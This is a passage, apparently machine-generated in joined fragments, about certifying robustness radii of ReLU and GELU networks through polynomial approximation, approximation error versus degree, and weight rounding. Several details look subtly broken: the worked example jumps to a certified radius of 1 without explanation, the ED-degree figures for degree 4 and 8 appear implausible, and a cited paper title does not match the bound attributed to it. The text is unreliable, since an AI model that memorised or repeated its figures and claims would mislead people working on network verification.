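This curve is a parabola at a distance of about 0.8637 from ξ, which certifies a radius of 0.863 for the ReLU network. The second score has no error, however, so a lead of 0.15 is enough. The nearest point with B = 0.15 is at distance 1.012, which exceeds R, so the certified radius is 1. The true margin is 1.020. It is therefore better to bound the error of the score difference directly than to assume that both scores have the largest possible error.

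For larger networks, Kern and colleagues compute proven bounds on the difference between a network's outputs and those of its polynomial version. They prove that the approximation error shrinks faster for networks with GELU activations than for networks with ReLUs. In one of their experiments, fitting a separate polynomial to each unit instead of one per layer reduced the error by a factor of at least 4.7.

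The ReLU is hard to approximate with a polynomial because of its kink. The best degree-D polynomial approximation to |t| on a fixed interval has an error roughly proportional to 1/D, so halving η requires about twice the degree. With 8 inputs, going from degree 4 to degree 8 raises the ED degree of a generic boundary from 13,120 to about 7.7 million. A verifier that handles the kinks directly is therefore usually better for ReLU networks.

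The transfer argument also covers small changes to the weights, such as rounding them for storage. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* bounds the change in a network's output by a sum of the changes to its parameters, each multiplied by the parameter's greatest possible influence on the output. This kind of bound can serve as η, so a certificate for the exact weights also holds for the rounded weights at a slightly smaller radius.
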